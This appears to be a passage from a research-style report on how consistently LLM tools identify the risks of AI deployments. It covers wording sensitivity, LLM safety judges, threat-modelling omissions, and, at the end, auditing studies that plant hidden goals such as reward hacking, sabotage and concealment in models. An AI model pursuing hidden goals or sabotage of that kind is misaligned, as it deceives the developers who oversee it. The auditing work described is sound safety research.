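| LITMUS | "is a risk" | 196 | 4 | 33 | 87 |
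| LITMUS | "is not a risk" | 177 | 23 | 11 | 109 |

Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that LITMUS is "far more consistent" than GPT-OSS-120B. They cite GPT-OSS-120B's false alarms, which rose from 32 to 55 under the denial, and interpret the rise as a bias towards predicting that a risk exists. LITMUS had an F1 score of 0.91 under both wordings.

That score stayed level because two large changes cancelled out. Under the denial, LITMUS raised 22 fewer false alarms but missed 19 more relevant risks. F1 weights these errors equally, although a miss matters more for monitoring. The paper also reports an accuracy of 0.94 for LITMUS under the denial, but its own counts give 0.89, almost the same as the 0.88 under the assertion.

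By verdict counts, LITMUS looks less consistent than GPT-OSS-120B. LITMUS judged the risk relevant in 229 of the 320 cases under the assertion and 188 under the denial, so at least 41 verdicts changed. GPT-OSS-120B's count rose from 231 to 255, so at least 24 changed. More verdicts may have changed in both cases, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the published totals.

LITMUS seems to have found support for whichever claim it started from. One possible reason is that the wording of the claim affects what the search returns or how the LLM reads the results. A lack of evidence probably does not explain the extra misses, because LITMUS treats a claim as unsupported when the search results are inconclusive. If the claim is that discrimination is not a risk, inconclusive results should count in favour of the risk and produce fewer misses.

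### From single verdicts to a complete list

A list is complete only if the AI catches every relevant category, so a miss rate of a few per cent per category can leave a much larger share of lists incomplete. If a deployment has *n* relevant categories and the AI catches each one independently with probability *r*, the chance of a complete list is *r*ⁿ.

When eight categories are relevant, changing the wording from the assertion to the denial cuts LITMUS's chance of a complete list from 85% to 38%. Under the assertion, it found 196 of 200 relevant risks, a recall of 0.98, and 0.98⁸ is 0.85. Under the denial, its recall was 0.885, and 0.885⁸ is 0.38. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives 96% under the assertion and 100% under the denial.

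Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A vague description may obscure several risks at once, so misses may cluster in a few deployments. In the extreme case, a recall of 0.885 could mean that 88.5% of lists are complete and the rest miss all eight categories. More lists would be complete than under independence, but the incomplete ones would miss far more categories.

Misses can also cluster in one category. If all the misses fell in one of the eight categories, an average recall of 0.885 would mean that the AI missed that category 92% of the time, and only 8% of lists would be complete. However the misses are distributed, this recall means an average of 0.92 omissions per deployment, compared with 0.16 at a recall of 0.98. A researcher would need to know which categories were omitted together to tell these situations apart.

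False alarms also change the length of the list. Suppose those eight categories are the only relevant ones among the 24 in the MIT taxonomy, and the false-alarm rates from the test apply to the other 16. LITMUS would then return about 12 categories under the assertion and between eight and nine under the denial. GPT-OSS-120B would go from about 12 to about 15. A reviewer who saw only one of these lists would have no reason to suspect that a different wording would change it.

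### How far the LITMUS figures carry over

Both systems judged one named risk at a time, which is easier than writing a list. A tool that reads a description and lists the risks itself could have much lower recall, particularly without reasoning.

The labels for the 120 irrelevant risks are less certain than those for the 200 relevant ones, because a chatbot chose the irrelevant risks. In one case, a system computes credit eligibility with fixed arithmetic from records of money flows, and the answer key lists unfair discrimination as irrelevant. Many lending specialists would disagree, since income and spending can differ between legally protected groups. Flagging discrimination there would have counted as a false alarm. Some of the 55 false alarms from GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be reasonable answers, and some of the caution that LITMUS showed under the denial may be a mistake.

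The relevant risks are better supported because each had already caused an incident. But the answer key has only one risk per incident, so the test cannot show whether either system would have found the other risks. The key also favours risks that people notice and report.

One of the relevant risks that LITMUS rejected came from Zillow, an American property company that closed its home-buying business after its software mispredicted house prices. The anonymised description was of a model that forecasts prices, and the risk was a lack of capability or robustness. LITMUS searched for evidence, found research reporting that machine learning predicts house prices very accurately, and counted this against the risk, although the risk had already materialised. Papers that introduce a forecasting method tend to report that it works, but they provide little information about a company that buys houses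 based on those forecasts.

In a second example, small differences in phrasing led LITMUS to opposite conclusions about the same risk. LITMUS split a robustness risk for an exam-marking system into two claims. For the claim about a grading system that uses algorithms, the search returned a paper praising a robust AI model, which LITMUS marked as contradicting the risk. For the claim about calculating students' exam scores, the search returned a warning that simple grading systems give unusable information, which LITMUS marked as supporting the risk.

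The 72% agreement in Tirupathi and colleagues' expert check of 50 of the tool's records is an average over three questions. Pairs of experts agreed 87% of the time on whether a smaller claim fitted the description, 67% on whether the retrieved text was relevant to it, and 62% on whether the text supported or contradicted it. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86, 0.58 and 0.52 respectively.

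On the three questions, LITMUS matched the expert majority for 98%, 81% and 86% of the records that had one. That is a good result, but on the last question all three experts agreed about only 22 of the 50 records, so the majority was often two against one. This disagreement is a reason not to read too much into a single changed verdict. It is a weaker defence of the 41, because the case was the same under both wordings, and any expert should answer both consistently.

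The researchers do not report running the same wording twice. LITMUS uses live web search, which can return different pages on different days, so some verdicts might have changed even with the same wording. But random variation would push verdicts both ways, and the totals moved strongly in one direction.

### How models respond to denials

Other studies suggest that language models have unusual difficulty with denials. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts, each in several wordings. Most of the models tended to answer "no", whether the question was "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" People, by contrast, tend to agree with whatever a survey question suggests.

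The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, the model that LITMUS runs on. It endorsed the suggested answer 1,289 times when asked whether it agreed, but only 269 times when asked whether it disagreed, because it so often replied "yes" to the second question. LITMUS also accepted fewer risks when the claim was a denial. The parallel is only suggestive, because LITMUS uses Llama to process claims and evidence rather than simply asking it for a yes or no. The legal questions also date from 2025 and required one-word answers.

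Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, with proposals worded as "They should do this" or "They should not do this". Four small open models rejected the first wording 76% of the time and the second 77%. Commercial models were mostly more consistent, but agreement between models still fell from 73% to 59% under the negative wording. Reasoning reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. The figures somewhat overstate the inconsistency, since human coders found that the agree-or-disagree scoring counted too many answers as endorsements.

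A person can also consistently reject both of those statements if they think an action is allowed but not required. There is no such middle position with risks, because a risk is either relevant to a deployment or not by the company's standard. The LITMUS test therefore avoids this ambiguity.

But it still tests more than rephrasing, because the model has to understand a negative and reverse its answer. A company can avoid most of that difficulty by never asking an AI to confirm that a risk does not apply, but ordinary rewording is harder to avoid.

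### Rewording that keeps the meaning

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of ordinary rewording separately from the randomness of the models. They gave 25 LLM judges 880 items from collections that people had already labelled. Each judge saw an item twice under one instruction, then twice under a second instruction with the same meaning. In one pair, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other asked whether it was "accurate". They took each judge's agreement with itself across the two wordings and subtracted its agreement with itself on the identical prompt.

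Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points when judges decided whether a statement was true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two answers, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. When they rated a summary's coherence from one to five, agreement fell by an average of 18.1 points. Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, so the researchers also grouped the judges by developer. After that correction, only the effects for truth and summary coherence were clearly larger than two points, the smallest difference the researchers thought mattered in practice.

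An earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, included an instruction that asked whether a text contained errors, which reversed the meaning "yes" had in the other instructions. This reversal made every judge look equally inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues now regard such reversals as a test of comprehension and exclude them. By that standard, the LITMUS figures should not be used to estimate the effect of everyday rephrasing, which is probably smaller.

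In this kind of test, a judge that answers identical prompts inconsistently can seem less sensitive to wording than it is. When the researchers called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly, rewording a factual question appeared to reduce agreement between its answers by 4.4 points. When they ran it inside an agent program, the apparent reduction was only 1.0 point. But its answers to identical prompts now matched only 91% of the time, down from 100%, so there was less agreement for rewording to reduce. Systems such as GAF-Guard also run their models inside agent programs, and a developer who tests one for prompt sensitivity should check how often its answers to the same request differ.

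Newer and larger models also show this noise. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine frontier models on tasks such as classifying unsafe or toxic text. The researchers repeated the prompt, added a meaningless string of characters, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these variations, between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The researchers expected judges to find these items uncertain, so verdicts on clear cases should change less often.

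If an AI judges each of the 24 MIT categories separately, flip rates of 2% and 9% would change about 0.5 and 2.2 categories per run. This is only a rough guide, because none of these judges was deciding which risks apply to a deployment. But it suggests that two runs of a scoping tool could easily differ by a category or two, even if the company made no substantive changes.

### Rewording that changes the meaning

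Some changes of wording should change the answer, so a stable list is not always a good sign. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both rewordings that should change the answer and rewordings that should not. LLM judges read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. Some rewrites of the policy kept its meaning, and three annotators had to agree that they did. Others made a strict policy lenient, for example by replacing "any violation" with "clear and significant violations".

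Rewrites that kept the meaning changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts for four small commercial models used as judges, beyond the changes that occurred when the same prompt was run again. For three of the four, the most disruptive edit was moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front, which was among the most trivial edits but changed up to 9.1% of verdicts. GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, showed no effect beyond its normal noise, although its verdicts varied between runs on 6.3% of identical prompts. Better models may therefore stop being sensitive to wording before they become consistent between runs, and either problem can drop a category from a list.

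Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts across the five judges, while rewrites that kept the meaning changed less than 10%. All but one of the 516 changes after the switch went from unsafe to safe, as they should. These results are hard to reconcile with Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. Their conclusion fits smaller changes of meaning better. For the small models, replacing "must not" with "should avoid" had about as much effect as rewrites that kept the meaning.

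For the scoping step, the large effect may matter more. "List every risk that could apply" and "list the significant risks" are different requests and should produce different lists. A company's template may use either one without anyone having decided how strict the standard should be. Omissions caused by the narrower wording would not be considered AI errors, but the company would still lack detectors for those risks. Someone who wanted a shorter list could also choose that wording deliberately.

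Small models can also fail to change their answers when a change in wording calls for it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the criterion that a judge had to apply to a medical answer, so that a pass should have become a fail. The seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 kept its original verdict in 68% of cases for answers from one model and 83% for answers from another. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been unclear. Still, the result suggests that a list can stay the same across different wordings without being reliable.

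The description of the deployment matters as much as the request. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) has models sort descriptions of AI systems into the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act. The paper notes that the choice between "limited" and "minimal" risk can go either way depending on the keywords, because the law does not define the boundary clearly. In *Atlas of AI Risks*, an LLM labelled 14 of 138 uses as low risk when experts thought the description gave too little information to decide. A company that writes a short description may therefore be told that its system is low risk when the model should have asked for more information.

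Even single words can matter. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had an LLM mark students' science answers, then altered the answers automatically. Swapping in synonyms lowered the LLM's accuracy more than adding typing errors did. Some of the swaps changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so a changed mark was not always an error. An employee who describes a chatbot as handling "customer details" instead of "personal data" could run into the same problem.

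The worked examples in a request can also change the result, as they did when the Usage Governance Advisor filled in its questionnaire. Tirupathi and colleagues describe existing risk tools as highly sensitive to the choice of examples, but they do not measure the effect. It should be tested properly, because IBM's own worked example is missing a privacy risk.

### Which changes move a category

Whether a change in a verdict affects monitoring depends on how the tool turns verdicts into a list. Many tools rate risks on a scale. In the test by Bellibatlu and colleagues, most of the disagreements about summaries were only one step on the scale. When they merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the average loss from rewording fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. A risk that slips from "high" to "medium" keeps its detector unless the company monitors only "high" risks.

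Rewording can change verdicts on clear cases as well as borderline ones. Weng and colleagues tested cases that human annotators had found either clear or ambiguous. After a rewrite that kept the meaning, between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases. Even for GPT-5.6-sol the share was 31%, though some of those changes will have been noise. In one example, an agent refused an obviously illegal request, and a judge changed its verdict after an irrelevant exception was moved to the front of the policy. A category that seems certain to be on the list can therefore drop off it when the request is reworded.

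The wording of the request affects results for some kinds of harm much more than for others. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of the instruction for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had it classify six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. For one of those models, DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. Most of that range remained when Zhang compared only versions with the same structure and style. Versions that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", or used similar phrases, were consistently stricter.

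Across all six models, the measured rate of harm varied by 39.6 percentage points for copyright, 5.4 for misinformation and 3.5 for cybercrime. It did not vary for harassment because the judge found no harmful responses under any wording. Zhang had no correct answers to compare with and did not repeat identical prompts, so the figures cannot show which wording was right or how much of the variation was noise. Copyright probably varied so much because people disagree about when paraphrasing a protected text becomes harmful. People disagree in similar ways about unfair discrimination, so its place on a risk list may depend just as much on the wording.

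## Which risks is an AI most likely to leave out?

If an AI left risks off its lists at random, a company could solve most of the problem by asking several times and merging the lists. Suppose the AI misses each relevant risk 20% of the time, independently on each run. After three runs, only 0.8% of the risks (0.2³) would be missing from the merged list. But if the AI misses the same fifth of the risks every time, the merged list will still be missing that fifth.

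Results from computer security suggest that omissions cluster. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5 tool for threat modelling, which means working out from a system's design how someone might attack it. They ran it on practice software with deliberately planted flaws. In a mock banking application with 63 flaws, the tool missed 9 with one extra round of documentation and 11 with two. It missed five flaws both times. If the misses were independent, the expected overlap would be 9 × 11 / 63, or about 1.6, and an overlap of five or more would occur less than 1% of the time. Both attempts started from the same diagram, so the tool may have lacked the facts needed to find those five.

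LLMs also miss some types of problem more often than others. In *PhysDox* (2026), people and LLMs looked for fatal flaws in plans for experiments that measure signals from the body. Domain experts and graduate students had high recall in nearly every category of flaw, while the LLMs' recall varied much more between categories. Different models may also miss the same risks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), LLMs and experts listed the limitations of cancer research papers. The LLMs tended to name the same limitations as each other, while the experts' answers differed and complemented one another. A second model may therefore add less to a list of risks than a second expert would.

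These results come from related tasks, so they do not show which risks of an AI deployment are left out. Plausible candidates are indirect harms, harms that few people have written about, and harms specific to one deployment.

### Indirect harm

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a paper on medical devices, warns that LLMs may miss hazards that are rare, indirect or caused by several things interacting, but it does not measure this. The best-known measurement comes from mobile networks.

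In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) gave five models the names of six threats to 5G networks and asked them to sort the threats using STRIDE. This scheme has six categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining access rights without authorization). A threat can belong to several categories. Each model answered with and without worked examples, and with and without web search, giving 20 answers per threat.

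One threat was eavesdropping on a link inside the network, which nearly all the answers classified only as information disclosure. The answer key also lists spoofing and tampering, because an attacker can replay the recorded traffic. The models' answers included the disclosure of information about a user when two of their phone's identifiers are matched, but missed the tampering that can follow, according to the key. Most answers also left out repudiation when an attacker sits between two parts of the network and alters the traffic, although the sender can then deny having sent the altered message.

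A scoping tool with the same weakness might list privacy loss for the complaints chatbot, because the chatbot handles customer records, but omit the harms that can follow from it. For example, a fraudster could use a leaked complaint history to impersonate the customer, and a detector for personal data in replies would not recognise the impersonation.

The answer key is open to question, though. One of the six threats is a rogue network component that impersonates a genuine one. The key lists this as information disclosure rather than spoofing. All five models chose spoofing and lost marks, although many security specialists would accept that answer. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy suggest that the models classified the threat from the network's perspective, while the key is based on the user's. They also concede that their classification "may not be unique". The key includes the later consequences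 of eavesdropping but excludes the impersonation in an impersonation attack, so it is weak evidence that models miss indirect harm in particular.

These models are now old, and they were given only the name of each threat. In a follow-up, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) gave eight small open models the same six threats along with descriptions. The description of eavesdropping states explicitly that it can result in spoofing and tampering, but the paper reports that the larger models could still misclassify secondary categories. No response from any of the eight models expressed uncertainty.

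With four worked examples, Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, chose 12 of the 14 correct labels, up from 6 without examples, but its wrong labels also rose from 6 to 11. Some of the gain in correct labels may come from the choice of examples, since one is nearly the same as a test threat and has the same answer. In the earlier study, all five models classified that threat perfectly once they had seen the examples, even without web search.

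Current models do list some indirect harms without prompting. In *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) asked five models in August 2026 for the ten most important risks of AI in that specialty, which uses instruments such as bronchoscopes to examine and treat the lungs. All five listed deskilling, the gradual loss of doctors' skills as they come to rely on AI. No single output of an AI system causes deskilling, so it is indirect in much the same sense as the missed 5G threats.

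All five lists included deskilling, but none ranked it above third. In an earlier survey by Marchi and Corbetta, 118 specialists ranked it first among twelve research priorities. That comparison favors deskilling, because it was the subject of the survey and a research priority is different from a serious risk. But rank matters if a tool limits the length of its list, and a limit of two would have removed deskilling from all five.

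Sometimes the catalogue leaves out indirect harm before any AI reads it. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which proposes warnings for chatbot users, excludes job losses, unequal access and environmental costs from its list of risks because one conversation cannot show them. That is sensible for a tool that reads conversations. When annotators tested the list on 100 real chats, they needed the category "other" for only 4 of the 111 problems they marked. This suggests that the list covers most problems visible in a conversation, but the test could not have revealed the excluded harms because the annotators saw only conversations. A company that borrowed the list for its scoping step would need to know about the exclusion.

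### Thinly documented harm

An LLM learns about risks mainly from text, so it may overlook those that few people have written about. MIT has published an analysis of which risks governance documents cover. It used an LLM to rate about 1,000 laws, proposals and similar texts against the 24 categories of its risk taxonomy. These were the categories at either end:

| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
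|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation |
| Compromise of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

An AI could leave out a risk because little has been written about it. LITMUS is the clearest example, because it requires published evidence to accept a claim that a risk applies. If nobody has written about the risk, the search finds nothing useful and LITMUS rejects the claim, even if the danger is real. An LLM that lists risks from memory has no such explicit rule, but its chance of listing each risk depends on the text it learned from. That chance will probably be low for a risk that rarely appears in discussions of customer-service chatbots.

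This is an inference, because none of these studies compares the risks an AI omits with how much people have written about each one. The effect should be weaker when a company asks about each risk by name, since models then tend to answer that it applies. A long record can also mislead, as it did in LITMUS's house-price case.

The MIT analysis is also an imperfect guide to what is in a model's training text. Its documents are mostly American, and many are federal proposals that never became law. MIT found that its LLM rater tended to count a risk as covered when a document merely used governance language. More importantly, governance documents are a tiny part of the training text. Journalists and researchers have written a great deal about AI's energy and water use, so the training text may cover environmental harm well even though few laws mention it. Some of the neglected categories would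 also be irrelevant to a complaints chatbot. Multi-agent risks are more worrying, because companies increasingly build products out of several AI agents, and a monitor for one agent's replies may miss problems that arise between agents.

A threat's age may be a better guide to whether an AI will leave it out than its coverage in law. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks the main risks to LLM applications. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares the expert judgements behind the ranking with a large collection of reported incidents. Experts expressed strong concern about two new threats, but there were almost no public incidents of either. An AI that relied on incident reports to decide what to monitor would probably have left out both.

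The closest thing to a direct test is the study by Adamov and colleagues, which compared Microsoft's threat-modelling tool with the one based on GPT-5. Microsoft's tool, which derives threats from a fixed library, found 35 of the mock bank's 63 flaws but missed all 10 in the bank's AI customer support. The GPT-5 tool, which could look up catalogues of attacks on AI systems, found all 10 in its best configurations. The tools differ in many other ways, so the missing reference material may not explain the whole difference. But the fixed library did badly on the newest category of flaws, and an LLM with up-to-date sources was able to find them.

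Experts' methods can have the same gaps as the written record. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, used the MIT categories but left AI welfare, meaning harm to AI systems themselves, out of its figures. AI welfare received low ratings, but the scale measured only harm to people and institutions, so the paper cautions against reading those ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. A model that learns from the published figures will get no information about AI welfare from them.

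### Harm specific to the deployment

Some harms depend on a company's own rules or circumstances. The firm behind the complaints chatbot might decide that slower service for customers who write in a second language counts as unfair discrimination. It can include this definition in its request to the AI, but the AI may still apply the one it learned in training.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested how far 13 LLM judges would follow a definition that differs from their own. The judges classified users' requests as safe or unsafe, mainly 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Let *f*(*x*ᵢ | *s*) be a judge's verdict on request *x*ᵢ under safety definition *s*. The judge's steerability is the share of the *N* verdicts that change when a new definition *s*′ replaces *s*:

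Steerability = (1/*N*) × Σ 𝟏[*f*(*x*ᵢ | *s*′) ≠ *f*(*x*ᵢ | *s*)]

The standard definition resembled those of the leading AI companies. Under one variant, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive subject counted as unsafe, including a request for information about where to get help. These variants should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but on average they changed about 5%. When Alloula and colleagues removed the definition, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of its original level, so the judges had apparently been relying on their own standard.

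The judges understood the new definitions better than these results suggest. When the researchers kept the same rules but removed every reference to safety and asked for "class 1" or "class 2", steerability more than doubled, though it still fell short of what the rules required. Most judges could also apply an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. The exceptions included Anthropic's Claude models, which misjudged 15% to 45% of requests that were dangerous by ordinary standards but had nothing to do with sport. Alloula and colleagues conclude that safety training gives judges a firm boundary that is hard to change with instructions.

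The variants here require a judge to go against its existing standard, either by treating harmless requests as unsafe or by accepting ones it was trained to flag. A lenient policy only requires the judge to overlook lesser violations, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the large effect that Weng and colleagues found when they switched from a strict policy to a lenient one.

Facts the judges didn't already know influenced them more than new rules did. On 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. Explaining regional terms in the multilingual requests did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already knew them. Judges changed their verdicts more often on requests whose words were rare in a large collection of web text. This gives some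 hope for thinly documented risks, because a model may accept a company's explanation of something it knows little about.

The judges gave verdicts on single requests, which is a different task from choosing a list of risks to monitor. Still, when a model decides what to monitor, a company's standard for discrimination reaches it the same way these definitions reached the judges, as an instruction that may contradict what the model learned. If the model does not follow that instruction, the company will get a generic list.

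Car safety is a closer parallel, because engineers derive hazards from a description of particular circumstances. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) contains 3,000 cases from industrial projects. Every case has the same fault, a car that produces drive force when it should not, but the situation varies by factors such as road layout, weather, speeds and who is nearby. Nine frontier models described the hazardous event, its physical consequences and the people at risk, and an LLM judge compared their answers with those of certified engineers.

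When the models had a few examples to follow, they scored above 0.95 out of 1 for covering the people at risk. This was the easier part because the description already named the road users involved. No model scored above 0.20 for the chain of events leading to the hazard. Wu and colleagues found that the models failed mainly by leaving out details of the scenario that were critical to the danger. The judge may have marked down some valid accounts that differed from the engineers', although its scores for the chain of events correlated strongly, at 0.81, with those of human experts.

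The models then rated each hazard. When the engineers thought a case needed special safety measures, the models said 14.9% of the time that ordinary quality management was enough. When prompted to write out their reasoning first, they said so 41.0% of the time. A hazard with this rating gets no special safety requirement, much as an omitted risk gets no detector. Reasoning had nearly eliminated errors on the word lists, where the rule was explicit, but here it made the models more likely to dismiss a real hazard.

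General security knowledge can miss risks specific to one application. In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent build a tennis court booking system three times under each of three conditions, then ran 221 hidden tests. The system typically failed 50 tests when the agent had no security requirements, 42 when it had a general security standard, and 36 when it had a security model written for that application. Most of the difference came from rules specific to the business, such as one that nobody may demote the last administrator. Failures on these rules fell from 17 to only 15 with the general standard, but to 9 with the specific model. For checks on users' input, a common topic in security guides, the specific model was no better than the general standard.

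Deployment-specific harm is the best supported of the three candidates, although the tennis test measured what the agent built, not which risks it would have listed. The evidence comes from recent models and several unrelated tasks. The evidence for indirect harm depends heavily on one disputed answer key, and nobody has directly tested the effect of thin documentation.

### Tests in which little went missing

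In another experiment, Grynets and colleagues found no complete omissions. They took an expert's threat model of a browser isolation system, which keeps web pages away from a user's computer. They gave an LLM pipeline only the system's architecture, including its components, users, data flows and trust boundaries, and had it work out the threats and risks.

The pipeline produced 12 threats and missed none of the 11 the expert had listed, covering five fully and six partly. It also fully covered four of the expert's six risks and partly covered the other two. Grynets and colleagues describe the main weakness as "framing rather than recall". For example, the expert listed an attacker taking over the system's control plane as a single threat, while the pipeline listed several narrower ones, including tampering with the audit log and compromise of the login service.

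This is strong evidence against the idea that LLMs inevitably overlook whole areas of risk, but it comes from a single system, and the matching relied on the researchers' judgement. The expert's model came from a public library, so the LLM may have seen it in training. The pipeline also had far more input than the few sentences a company might type into GAF-Guard.

The GPT-5 tool tested by Adamov and colleagues also did well, finding all 7 known flaws in a cloud application. In the mock bank, it found 46 of 63 from the diagram alone and 54 with some project documentation. Combining its two attempts with documentation raised the total to 58. The tool missed fewer when it had more information, which fits the view that many omissions reflect facts missing from the description. However, the score did not penalise irrelevant threats, so a tool could do well by listing many threats.

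The answers from Marchi and Corbetta's five models also had few gaps. Their 50 risks fell into eight broad areas, and only three of the 40 possible pairings of model and area were missing. Any two models together covered all eight areas. But Marchi and Corbetta derived the areas from the models' own answers, so a risk that all five models missed could not show up as a gap.

An older comparison was less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six LLM tools with lists by human novices and experts, for two biometric identification systems. The tools did particularly badly on the threats that experts had found. Software matched threats by measuring how similar their descriptions were, so it may have missed matches when a tool described a threat in different terms or split it into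 parts. Adamov and colleagues raise another objection to such comparisons. Experts also disagree and overlook threats, so a difference from an expert's list may not be the tool's mistake.

### When a partial match counts as an omission

The score for the same 11 threats depends heavily on how one counts the six partial matches. Grynets and colleagues report 45% if partial matches count for nothing, 73% if each counts as half, and 100% if each counts in full.

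For monitoring, the right weight depends on the detectors that the company builds from the list. Suppose the 11 threats cause equal harm, the company has a perfect detector for each fully covered threat, and its detectors catch a share *p* of the harm from each partly covered one. The share of all harm detected is then:

*D* = (5 + 6*p*) / 11

The three published scores correspond to *p* = 0, 0.5 and 1. A list that looks complete could therefore leave more than half of the harm undetected, or it could work very well. When the pipeline split the takeover of the control plane into narrower threats, it lost marks because they didn't match the expert's category, but engineers may find it easier to build detectors for tampered logs and login failures than for the broader threat.

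Categories that are too broad cause the opposite error by hiding omissions, as they did in companies' risk disclosures. All six STRIDE categories concern security, so most of them would fall under one heading in the MIT taxonomy, security vulnerabilities and attacks. Every model in the 5G study would have got eavesdropping right under that heading. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the specialists' survey that used the MIT taxonomy, cautions that its 24 groupings may have masked important distinctions.

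A generous scoring rule can have the same effect as a broad category. *PriMod4AI* (2026), which evaluates tools that look for privacy threats, uses a measure that counts a category as covered once the tool has named one threat in it. Under this measure, an AI could get full credit for data disclosure by naming only the risk that the complaints chatbot reveals one customer's data to another. The company might then build a detector for personal data in the chatbot's replies and never check whether the chatbot was sending customers' complaints to an outside supplier.

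## What happens when AI testing agents choose where to look?

When an AI's list of risks differs from an expert's, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. Researchers who test AI models can avoid this difficulty by planting a known problem. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, give it to an investigator who doesn't know what the problem is, and count how often the investigator finds it.

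Automated red-teaming uses AI to search for inputs or situations that make another AI system misbehave. Some red-teaming agents follow instructions about what to look for, while others decide for themselves. An agent that decides for itself has a similar job to an AI that chooses which risks to monitor, since both must pick a few problems to pursue out of a very large number.

### Planting a problem and counting who finds it

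Anthropic tested human investigators before AI agents, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One group trained a model to have a hidden goal of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways its developers did not intend. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it.

Unlike people, who know the answer after playing this game once, AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often they succeed. In July 2025, Anthropic published results for three agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. The first, an investigator, could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings. It found the hidden goal in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the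 success rate rose to 42%.

That is a large improvement, but smaller than one might expect from many independent attempts. If each independent run has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is 1 − 0.87ᵏ, which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. The runs may have tended to miss the goal for the same reasons, or one investigator may have found the goal but the combining step failed to select it as the right answer. Anthropic developed the agents on this game, so they may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

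The second agent prioritised breadth, holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. People had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced, so this score measures the agent and its reviewers together. With only ten behaviours, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

Researchers told the third agent which behaviour to look for, and in 88% of runs it built a test that correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The three tasks differ in other ways too, so the gap between 88% and 13% doesn't measure how hard it is to choose a target. But other agents have also done well when people chose the target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents one named failure at a time, such as privacy violation, and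 several benchmarks that measure it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed a fix. The researchers had no chance to refine their ideas, so the comparison favoured the agents.

None of these figures measures how often an agent flags a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The three models were easier to catch because they had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

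### Fourteen hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 different planted behaviours, because a single hidden goal cannot show which kinds of problem agents tend to miss. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, need a trigger. The researchers used two methods to teach each behaviour to Llama 3.3 70B and two methods to train the model not to confess, producing four models per behaviour and 56 in all.

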